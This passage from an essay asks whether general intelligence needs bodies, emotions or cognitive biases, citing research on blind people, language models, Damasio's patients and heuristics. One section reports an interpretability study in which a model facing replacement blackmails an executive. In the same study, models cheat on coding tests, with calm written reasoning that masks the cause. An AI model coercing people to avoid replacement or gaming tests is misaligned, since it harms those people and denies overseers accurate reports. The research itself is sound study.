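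Research on blindness tests what people know as well as what they can recognise. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people had broadly similar ideas of how animals look but differed over the details. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In an experiment by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour to group them.

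A newer experiment, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted*, found a similar pattern. Blind and sighted people had much knowledge in common and differed most on animals, which most people know by sight and seldom touch. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, which compared 21 adults blind from birth with 22 sighted adults, suggests that some of the brain's organisation also develops without sight.

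So people can learn a lot about colour and appearance from what others tell them. But the sorting experiment suggests that someone who learns this way may know that strawberries and tomatoes are both red without ever thinking to group them.

All of these people still have bodies, however. Someone born without arms has eyes and legs, and a blind person can touch and hear. Their cases are strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't depend on any one of the limbs or senses they lack, but they don't show whether a mind could do without all of them at once.

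### What language models know about the senses

A model that has learned only from text comes closer to that case. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four language models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with people's ratings. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500, which together cover 18 scales. Seven scales have no direct link to the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions with a particular body part, such as the foot or the mouth.

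The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions that people had received. Their one change was to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the model they were testing kept answering that it had no body and couldn't experience anything. The test therefore measured knowledge about human experience rather than experience itself.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the scales without a direct link to the senses, but in only 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the action scales. Those six sensory and action results all came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The other models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, fell short of human agreement on every sensory and action scale. The gap remained when the researchers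 allowed for how concrete or abstract the words were.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and their advantage over the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM was largest on scales closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only about 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Learning from images also seemed to help with touch, so Xu and colleagues suggest that one sense can partly make up for another. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Better training on text may have produced some of the improvement, since DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text alone, did about as well as GPT-4.

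The four main models all came out in 2023, and the size of the gap may have changed since. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that GPT-4o-mini, a more recent but small model, still did badly before fine-tuning. The match between its pattern of word similarities and the human one scored 0.192, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

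Further training on human ratings of sensations and actions raised the model's score on 1,572 English words to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.577, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's score for actions rose from 0.105 to 0.345.

The improvement depended heavily on the form of the training. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings did not improve on 5 of the 11 scales. Someone who has tasted ginger can use that knowledge to rate its flavour, season a soup or guess what is missing from a cake, but what the model learned was much harder to carry over from one task to another.

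### Knowledge from other people's bodies

Defenders of language models can reply that these systems draw on other people's bodily experience. A model learns from far more writing about heat, pain, balance and the weight of things than anyone could read. Xu and colleagues mention the suggestion that language can act as a kind of substitute body for such a model. Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that humans, too, can learn about an experience through other people's words.

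But this knowledge is second-hand, and it has gaps because people don't bother to write down what every reader knows. A recipe writer tells readers to crack two eggs, but not how hard to grip them. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did worst on actions. People may describe movement less often than sights and sounds, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved.

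If descriptions of movement are merely scarce, developers could supply more of them, and a few thousand ratings did help GPT-4o-mini a great deal. But no amount of description will be enough if the knowledge comes only from practice. Each explanation is probably true of different kinds of knowledge. Ratings can record that people kick with their feet, but people can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it.

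Learning from text is also very inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. This is a good reason to think that human learning relies on more than words. But the inefficiency isn't a serious obstacle to Good's argument as long as the text exists and somebody can pay for the computing, because his machine has to be capable but doesn't have to learn efficiently.

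Relying on second-hand knowledge is a greater handicap in research, which studies things nobody yet knows. A machine trying to make a new material for computer chips would need to know how that material behaved, and it couldn't learn this from existing writing. But people can't find this out with their unaided senses either. They use microscopes and other instruments, whose readings a machine can receive directly. The machine would need contact with the physical world, but instruments could provide it without anything like a human hand or eye.

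### Moravec's paradox and robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Mitchell uses this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, to explain why people keep underestimating how hard AI will be. We see and walk without effort, so we assume both are simple.

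Moravec's explanation, as Mitchell quotes it, is that evolution has had a billion years to refine the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a recent addition that works only because this older knowledge of how to perceive and move supports it. Good similarly guessed that most of the difficulty would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

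Moravec's paradox counts against the view that a machine must acquire bodily skill of its own before it can do advanced intellectual work, even if human reasoning rests on sensorimotor skill. Language models have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but they can't tie a shoelace. Moravec could answer that the models got the older sensorimotor knowledge from people's writing, but they would still have solved the problems without acquiring bodily skill of their own.

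The list of things that are easy for people and hard for machines has also become shorter. In 2021 Mitchell included carrying on a conversation, which language models now do fluently. She also noted that self-driving cars, predicted for 2020, had not arrived. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, though several years late and only within areas their operators choose.

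Robots have improved partly by adopting the methods behind language models. Older designs usually had separate programs for perceiving, deciding and moving. Jiang and colleagues describe newer ones in which a single neural network turns camera images and other sensor readings into motor commands. They consider a shortage of training data the critical bottleneck. Language models could learn from text people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands and feet do from moment to moment.

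Companies therefore have to produce this record themselves. According to Jiang and colleagues, Tesla's driving system learns from sensor recordings by millions of cars. The Chinese company UBTECH has people demonstrate tasks while its equipment records positions and forces. Others generate practice data in simulation, which is cheaper, but a simulation never matches the real world exactly, so a skill that works in it may fail outside it.

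The shortage of data suggests a different explanation of the paradox, at least for machines that learn from examples. They may do well at mathematics and badly at housework because people have written down so much more about mathematics. In that case, robots should improve as recordings accumulate. A thousand robots working around the clock would collect nearly 9 million hours of experience in a year, about as much as a child would get in 2,000 years at twelve waking hours a day. Robots can also share what they learn faster than children, who have to teach one another. But a robot may learn less from a million hours at the same warehouse shelf than from a week in a kitchen, so total hours may be a poor guide to progress.

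Limited robots would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent it. AI systems can write and test software without hands, but somebody has to build chip factories and repair power lines. Until robots can do this work, growth that depends on new hardware will go no faster than people can build that hardware.

### What a machine needs in place of a body

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, to language combined with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They think chatbots now fall short mainly because they have no body and apparently no awareness.

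All humans have bodies, whether or not they can write a symphony, so we can't tell from human history what the body contributes to writing one. The AI agents whose conference papers were rejected in 2026 failed mostly at judgement, which isn't clear evidence that they needed bodies. A critic could say that people acquire this sort of judgement by living in the physical world, but it seems at least as likely that researchers acquire it by watching many projects fail.

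One reading of the objection is that bodies are integral to human intelligence, and the evidence supports a mild version of this claim. The body adds detail to what people know and helps them when a task is difficult, but people born without arms or sight are as generally intelligent as anyone else. A stricter reading is that any general intelligence would need a body with the same limits as ours. People born without arms or sight are also the best evidence against this reading, because if they can do without hands or eyes, it is hard to see why a machine would need human versions of them.

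The functional reading fits the evidence best. A general intelligence needs information about the world, a way to test its ideas, and something that makes one outcome better than another. In people, the body provides much of this. A machine can get it from text, instruments and training scores, though so far these have given machines a poorer knowledge of movement than people have. That is a serious deficiency in a machine that has to cook or nurse. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so a machine that couldn't fold a shirt could still meet it, provided that its ignorance of the physical world didn't spoil its designs.

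No existing machine shows that intelligence can arise without any bodily experience, because even a model trained only on text has learned from people who could see and touch. But Good's argument doesn't require intelligence to arise that way, since he expected people to build the first ultraintelligent machine and teach it what they knew.

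## Whether general intelligence needs emotions

Mitchell counts emotions among the human traits that may be inseparable from general intelligence. Anyone who reasons with limited time has to decide what to think about, when to stop, and what is urgent enough to interrupt everything else. Emotions can disturb reasoning, but in people they also seem to help with these decisions, so a machine without emotions would need another way to make those decisions.

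### What emotions do for a thinker

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, developed an early version of this idea in reply to a critic. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained that human thinking is always tied to emotions and nearly always serves several motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and seemed to have only one goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Simon agreed that this described the programs of the time and tried to show how to add what they lacked.

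In Simon's account, a mind that can attend to only a few things at once needs a way to stop working on one goal and move on to the next. It can stop when it has succeeded, when the result is good enough, when it has spent too long, or when every method it knows has failed. He calls the last two impatience and discouragement. A program without them could work on an insoluble problem forever, even though they sound like human failings.

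A mind like this could put its goals in a queue and deal with them one at a time, as long as none was urgent. But someone who smells smoke should respond immediately. Simon therefore adds an interrupt system, which monitors for urgent problems during the main task and can interrupt it. He identifies emotion with this system. A loud noise, hunger or a memory that causes anxiety can trigger it.

The theory explains why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off in alarm to look at the road, while an experienced one can talk and watch the road at the same time. The theory also explains panic, which happens when an intense alarm doesn't stop and interrupts the response to the emergency as well as the original task. A machine with an interrupt system could fail in the same way, whether or not it felt anything.

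Simon largely ignored feelings, which he assumed resulted from the bodily arousal that an interruption causes. He admitted that his theory probably didn't cover some emotions, such as being deeply moved by music. If an emotion were only an interruption, computers in 1967 would already have had emotions, because they could suspend one program to deal with an urgent signal.

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions help us decide which facts to ignore, a problem that logic alone can't solve. Every action has countless consequences, nearly all of them irrelevant. Someone who moves a vase doesn't stop to consider whether this will change the price of tea. A machine can't decide which facts to ignore by examining each one, because it would then have ignored none of them. On de Sousa's account, emotions make some facts stand out and keep others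 out of mind. A frightened person notices the exits, for example, though an angry person may overlook evidence that nobody meant any offence.

These arguments make a good case that any thinker with limited time needs something to direct its attention, but they don't show that it has to be an emotion. A language model, for example, learns in training how much weight to give each earlier word when it predicts the next one.

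### Elliot

The best-known evidence that people reason badly without emotion comes from a patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). According to a popular account by Silicon Canals, Elliot was an accountant who had a tumour removed from his frontal lobe. He still scored in the superior range on cognitive tests, but he lost his job because he would spend whole afternoons deciding how to file one document. He also entered business partnerships that anyone else would have refused within minutes.

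Elliot is almost certainly patient E.V.R. in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994). He had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. His memory was normal, and he could solve social problems and ethical dilemmas described to him about as well as healthy people could. He also got a perfect score on a card-sorting test in which people must work out a rule and then drop it when it stops working. Yet in his own life he repeatedly made decisions against his interests and didn't learn from the results.

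Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). When something turns out badly, the brain links that kind of situation to the bodily state that went with it, such as a tight stomach. A similar situation later triggers the same reaction, which marks an option as bad before the person has analysed it. For example, someone whose business partner once cheated them may feel uneasy about a similar offer and turn it down at once. On this account, Elliot could still list his options and predict their results, but they seemed much alike to him because no bodily reaction marked them as good or bad.

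### The Iowa Gambling Task

Elliot did well on every laboratory test, so Bechara and colleagues designed one that was more like his daily life. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much money as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player learns about only after turning the card. The game stops after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance.

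| Deck | Pay per card | Pay for 10 cards | Penalties in 10 cards | Net result | Kind of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Frequent, smaller |
| B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 | Rare, larger |
| C | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Frequent, smaller |
| D | $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 | Rare, larger |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose the loan and another $500. A player who took them all from C and D would finish with $4,500.

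Bechara and colleagues tested 44 healthy people, E.V.R. and six other patients with similar damage. The healthy players tried every deck and at first often went back to A and B, probably because these paid more. They gradually moved to C and D. The patients also tried every deck, but kept returning to A and B and took more cards from them overall. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general doesn't explain the result. E.V.R. took the test three more times over the following months and never improved, whereas healthy players did.

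After a large penalty, the patients avoided the deck it came from for a while, as healthy players did, but they soon went back to it. In another version of the game, which put the penalties first and the rewards later, the patients seemed to care more about the immediate penalty than the delayed reward. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were short-sighted about both good and bad future consequences, rather than greedy for rewards or indifferent to punishment.

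The Iowa researchers looked for somatic markers by measuring how well players' skin conducted electricity, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared 7 patients with 12 healthy people. Both groups responded after they won or lost money. With experience, the healthy players also began to respond while they were deciding which deck to choose from, but the patients never did.

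In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues then paused the game from time to time to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat before risky choices, when they still could not explain which decks were better. Some of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. The paper suggests that an unconscious bias guides people before they reason about a choice, and that without it, knowledge may not be enough to choose well.

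### What the players knew

The claim that healthy players chose well before they knew why depends on how carefully the researchers questioned them. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) thought the original questions were too vague to reveal everything players knew. They repeated the experiment with one group and gave another group a more detailed questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result and number of losses in ten cards.

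These players knew much more than the 1997 experiment suggested. They were more reliable at reporting which decks were better than at choosing them. When they chose well, their conscious knowledge was nearly always good enough to explain the choice. An unconscious signal from the body might still have helped, but the experiment no longer gave any reason to think so.

The Iowa group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the original experiment, without testing patients or measuring skin conductance. This is a reasonable defence of one part of the hypothesis. If some patients know which decks are bad and choose them anyway, conscious knowledge isn't always enough to choose well, however early healthy people acquire it. But the reply doesn't answer the challenge to the evidence that feelings come before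 knowledge.

The 2015 review *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists other problems. It is unclear whether the emotional responses come before the choices or follow from them, and healthy players vary widely in how they play. The review also reports a reply to the critics, which is that Damasio never claimed somatic markers had to be unconscious or replace reasoning. This reply makes the hypothesis easier to defend but harder to test, because both sides can explain a player who consciously knows which deck is better and also has a feeling about it.

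### Valuation or feeling

In laboratory tests, patients with brain damage like Elliot's still reacted when they won or lost, so they had not lost all emotion, but they didn't react to the prospect of winning or losing. They knew what would probably follow from a choice, but this knowledge had too little influence on what they did. These results fit a narrower description of Elliot's case than the one often given, that he lost his emotions and could no longer decide.

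This shows that a thinker needs a way to turn predictions into preferences, but not that the preferences have to come from feelings in the body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the subject, Damasio himself thought the brain usually bypasses the body and uses an "as-if body loop", which represents the bodily state without producing it. If a brain can usually do without physical responses such as sweating and a tight stomach, a machine may be able to do without them entirely.

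Other scientists doubt that the body plays much part in producing emotions, even in people. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, describes the evidence against an important role for bodily responses as "rather overwhelming" and criticises Damasio for reviving a weaker form of the idea. Simon had already cited experiments in which animals still showed normal emotional behaviour after researchers destroyed most of the nerve connections that produce bodily arousal.

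In an opinion article, Inzlicht (2015) argues that negative emotion is an integral part of cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction. In one test of this ability, people must name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. Inzlicht suggests that the conflict is slightly unpleasant, which helps people notice it and try harder. But Inzlicht also treats emotions as combinations of simpler parts, including bodily changes, judgements about a situation and conscious experience. A machine might need a signal that something is going wrong without needing the other parts.

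### Value functions

In reinforcement learning, a value function is an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. A common version adds up the expected rewards but gives less weight to later ones:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts.

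The average card in the Iowa task shows what γ does. A card from deck A pays $100 and costs $125 in penalties on average, while a card from deck C pays $50 and costs $25. Suppose for simplicity that the penalty always comes one step after the payment:

| Discount factor | Value of deck A | Value of deck C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 100 − 112.5 = −12.5 | 50 − 22.5 = 27.5 | C |
| γ = 0.2 | 100 − 25 = 75 | 50 − 5 = 45 | A |

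In both rows, the machine has the same information and no feelings. When γ falls below 0.5, it starts to choose the bad deck, much as the patients did even when they knew it was bad. This shows that a fault in valuation alone can cause a failure to use knowledge about the future, though it isn't a theory of what was wrong with E.V.R.

A value function also lets a machine learn before it finishes a task. Suppose that a program estimates that it has a 50% chance of solving a problem, tries one approach, and after a few steps lowers its estimate to 10%. If it moves its old estimate halfway towards the new one, it will give the approach a 30% chance next time and choose an alternative rated at 40% instead. The drop works rather like disappointment, because it makes the program less likely to repeat the choice.

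The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made this comparison in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man still did fine on tests but took hours to decide which socks to wear. This sounds like a version of Elliot's story, but it goes further than the laboratory evidence, since patients with similar damage still reacted to wins and losses. Sutskever thought the case suggested that emotions adjust the human value function in some important way that evolution built in.

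He thought emotions work so well because they are simple enough to stay useful in a world very different from the one they evolved in. A more complicated guide to behavior might work very well only in its original conditions. Simple guides can still mislead people, as he said hunger does when food is abundant.

When Patel asked what the machine-learning equivalent of emotions would be, Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing", but said there was no great analogy because value functions didn't then play a prominent part in training. He also said that developers could do anything without a value function that they could do with one, only more slowly. If he is right, a machine without this counterpart of emotion would learn inefficiently but could still have general intelligence.

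Emotions also do things that a value function doesn't. Fear and anger may both mean that a situation is bad, but fear prepares people to run and anger prepares them to fight. A value function gives a single number, which can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't interrupt what a machine is doing or direct its attention unless designers add parts that do. A machine that did everything emotions do in Simon's and de Sousa's accounts would need other mechanisms as well as a value function.

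### Emotion representations in language models

Language models may have acquired something closer to emotions without anyone designing it. A model can better predict what a character in a story will do next if it represents whether the character is calm or desperate. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

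They began with 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they took the average activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left an "emotion vector", a pattern that represents what is distinctive about that emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

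The vectors responded to the meaning of a text as well as its words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded cheerful. The vectors also formed a pattern like the one psychologists find in people, with pleasant emotions separated from unpleasant ones and intense from mild.

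Sofroniew and colleagues then altered the representations by adding vectors to the model's activations or subtracting them, a method called steering. They first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity made the model more likely to choose it, and adding the "hostile" vector made the model less likely to. The representations therefore affected something like valuation.

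Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting the same amount, or adding "calm" instead, reduced it to zero. The researchers used the early version because the final one recognised the test too often.

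In another experiment, the model had to write code for seven tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that passed the tests but didn't solve the task. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the strongest steering against desperation to about 70% with the strongest steering towards it. A model steered towards desperation could cheat while its written reasoning was completely calm, so someone who read only that reasoning would have missed the cause.

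Some of the drawbacks resemble those of human emotions. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. No emotion was simply better in larger amounts. Extra calm reduced cheating but also made the model more likely to flatter users and agree with them when they were wrong.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. They also point out large differences from human emotions. The model has no heartbeat or hormones, and it uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and people in stories. They found no lasting mood. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The model can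 look back at earlier text, so it may be able to behave consistently without a lasting mood.

Other researchers have reported similar representations in other models. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Wang and others, who traced emotional expression to particular components of language models and changed it by intervening on them. They also cite Soligo and others, who studied distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training to reduce it.

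These experiments support Mitchell in one respect. Developers trying to build a capable assistant produced one with counterparts of human emotions, including some of their drawbacks. But the model learned from human writing, so this would probably have happened whether or not intelligence requires emotions. A better test would be to remove the emotion representations and see whether the model got worse at planning or research. Sofroniew and colleagues instead changed the strength of the representations and measured the effect mainly on preferences and misconduct.

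### A limit or a working part

Emotions play a functional part in human intelligence, but the evidence favours the functional reading of the objection (general intelligence needs something that serves the same functions as emotions) over the strict one (it needs emotions themselves). A general intelligence has to value outcomes, notice emergencies and know when to give up. Machines already do each of these things to some extent, in ways that don't much resemble human emotions. None of the evidence shows that they would have to feel afraid or disappointed to do them well.

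A machine wouldn't escape every drawback, however. If it stops a search early, it will sometimes miss a better answer, and if it watches for emergencies, it will have some false alarms. More computing power would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't correct bad priorities, such as putting too little weight on the future.

Good's machine would need to make sound valuations in research, where they are hard to learn. A chess program can learn which positions are promising from millions of quick games, but it may take a year to find out whether a research project was worth starting. Poor judgement of this kind was the main failing of the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

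## Whether irrational biases are part of intelligence

Mitchell suspects that people's "irrational" biases, like their emotions, help make them general thinkers. Psychologists call a judgement biased when it departs systematically from the rules of logic or probability. Statisticians use the same word for a method whose estimates are wrong on average. Much of the evidence that biases are useful concerns the statisticians' kind, and it doesn't always show that the mistakes psychologists have found are useful.

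### How people misjudge probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known account of these mistakes in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They argued that people estimate probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, called heuristics, which are generally "quite useful" but sometimes lead to severe errors.

In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches of people supposedly drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. Some participants heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. One sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 with no children, who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The sketch contained no information about his profession, so the right answer was 70% for participants who had heard there were 70 engineers and 30% for the others,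 but both groups said 50%.

Bayes' rule shows how large the error is. The odds that someone is an engineer equal the odds before reading the sketch, multiplied by how many times more likely the sketch is to describe an engineer than a lawyer. The starting odds were 70 to 30 for one group of participants and 30 to 70 for the other. For any sketch, the first group's odds should have been (70/30)², or about 5.4, times the second group's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. When there was no sketch, participants used the proportions correctly.

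Good wrote in 1965 that a rational person should allow for such starting probabilities in every practical inference, and that people nearly always do so to some extent. Dick's case shows that even an uninformative description can stop them from doing so. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judged how closely each person resembled a typical engineer or lawyer. Judging by resemblance is quick and often accurate. But the participants already knew the proportions and could have used them with almost no effort, so it's hard to see how ignoring them made anyone more intelligent.

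### The cost of thinking

Other departures from ideal reasoning are easier to defend, because ideal reasoning can take more time and effort than the result justifies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. Bounded rationality is good decision-making by such an agent. For example, a house-hunter can decide what would be good enough and take the first house that meets that standard, without viewing every house in the city.

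The statistician L. J. Savage noticed in 1967 that the standard theory of rational choice has absurd consequences because it ignores the cost of thinking. The theory implies that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a theory could allow for this cost, but was inclined to believe that this would lead to a paradox.

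Good had already written in his 1965 paper that anyone who maximises expected utility must also allow for the "expected cost of information handling including theorizing". He later called this type II rationality, as opposed to type I, which makes no such allowance. He used the idea to explain why listeners settle on one word and discard any doubt about what the speaker said. Keeping a probability for every word the speaker might have said would lose less information, but would take more work later.

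Computer scientists now call the study of such choices rational metareasoning. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes the aim as choosing the computation with the highest net value:

net value = expected value of the resulting decision − cost of the computation

Suppose a correct answer is worth $100 and a wrong one nothing. A rule of thumb is right 80% of the time and costs $1 in computing, while a full analysis is right 95% of the time and costs $20. The rule of thumb nets $79 on average and the analysis $75, so a rational agent uses the rule of thumb and accepts more errors. If the price of computing falls by 90%, the averages become $79.90 and $93, and the same agent should switch to the full analysis.

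Good's principle therefore implies that an ultraintelligent machine would give up many human shortcuts, because it could use better methods. It would still keep some, because no computer can find the best line of play in chess, and designing a new machine is a much larger problem.

### When a bias improves accuracy

In these examples, a shortcut saves effort but loses some accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make the stronger claim that shortcuts can be more accurate than thorough methods, even when getting information and computing take no effort. If they are right, a machine might have a reason to keep some biases no matter how fast it is.

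One of their examples is take-the-best, a rule people might use to guess which of two cities is larger. It goes through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, stops at the first clue that distinguishes the two cities, and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer's team compared it on 20 sets of real data with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights every clue. Regression did better on the cases used to calculate its weights, but take-the-best did better on new cases, although it looked up only 2.4 clues on average, compared with 7.7 for regression. Even counting every clue equally predicted new cases better than regression. When the team asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, the theorists typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

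Regression lost because it overfitted, which means that it treated accidents in its data as real patterns. A very flexible curve through 30 daily temperatures in London has the same fault, since it passes close to those 30 points but predicts other days badly. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average estimate over all possible samples. Variance measures how much the estimates change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict.

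Many people don't appreciate that small samples vary more than large ones. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 students whether a hospital with about 45 births a day or one with about 15 would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. More than half the students said the numbers would be about the same, but the small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25.

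A method can reduce variance by accepting some bias. Suppose that the true mean of some quantity is 1 and that single observations have a variance of 4. Someone who doesn't know the mean could estimate it by the average of n observations, which has no bias and a variance of 4/n. Or they could use half the average. Half the average is 0.5 too low on average, so its squared bias is 0.25, but its variance is only 1/n. The expected squared errors are:

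| Observations | Sample average | Half the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 |

The bias more than halves the error when there are two observations, leaves it unchanged when there are 12, and greatly increases it when there are 100. The benefit also depends on the true mean being close to zero. If it were 10, half the average of two observations would have an expected squared error of 25.5, compared with 2 for the average itself. Whether a bias helps depends on what the world is like, and this is also true of take-the-best. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built, it did better than a more thorough version of itself, and in another it did worse.

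Investors face the same problem when they try to calculate the best portfolio from past prices. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods for doing this with simply dividing the money equally among the available assets, and none was consistently better. Errors in estimating future returns outweighed the gains from the calculation. The economists estimated that a standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to do better than equal division for a portfolio of 25 assets.

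### Why Good and his critics can both be right

Gigerenzer and Brighton reject the view that more information is always better, and they name Good as an example of that view. In a 1967 paper, Good proved that an agent who maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by using relevant evidence as by ignoring it. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the philosopher Gregory Wheeler quotes Good's condition that the cost of collecting and using the evidence must be negligible.

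Good's result is compatible with the numbers above, because his agent combines new evidence with what it already believes. Suppose an agent starts by expecting the unknown mean to be near zero, with a variance of 2, and that everything follows a bell curve. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate is half the average of the observations after two of them, and 98% of the average after 100. The agent uses all the evidence, but it gives a small sample much less weight than a large one. It is therefore strongly biased, in the statisticians' sense, when it has little data, and this bias mostly disappears as data accumulate.

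Any machine that learns from limited data should be biased in this way, so the functional reading of the objection is correct here. But the machine's bias doesn't have to be fixed, and not every human mistake can be justified this way. The participants who read about Dick relied on worthless new evidence and ignored solid background knowledge, while the agent in the example does the reverse.

Wheeler describes another way in which ignorance can help even a perfect reasoner. In a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, two players each receive 2 points if neither knows which of two situations they are in. If one player finds out, and the other knows this, the other player changes strategy to avoid a loss, and the informed player gets at most 1.5. Similarly, people avoid used-car dealers because the dealers know which cars are bad. Few people might be willing to trade with a machine they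 knew to be far better informed than they were. But this disadvantage comes from how others react, and there are ways to reduce it besides making the machine a worse thinker, such as the warranties that car dealers offer.

### A machine with different limits

Griffiths tries to explain human intelligence by three limits on human life. A table sets out what each limit produces in people and why a machine may escape it:

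| Human limit | Human ability it helps to explain | Position of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Time: less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime | Learning from a few examples | It can practise for many human lifetimes |
| Computation: one brain of fixed power | Breaking a problem into parts | Its owners can add processors |
| Communication: no direct copying between brains | Language, teaching and institutions | It can copy data and learned skills directly |

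He thinks limited computing power also explains why people disappoint psychologists but impress computer scientists. It forces people to use shortcuts, which cause errors, but it has also made them very good at using the computing power they have.

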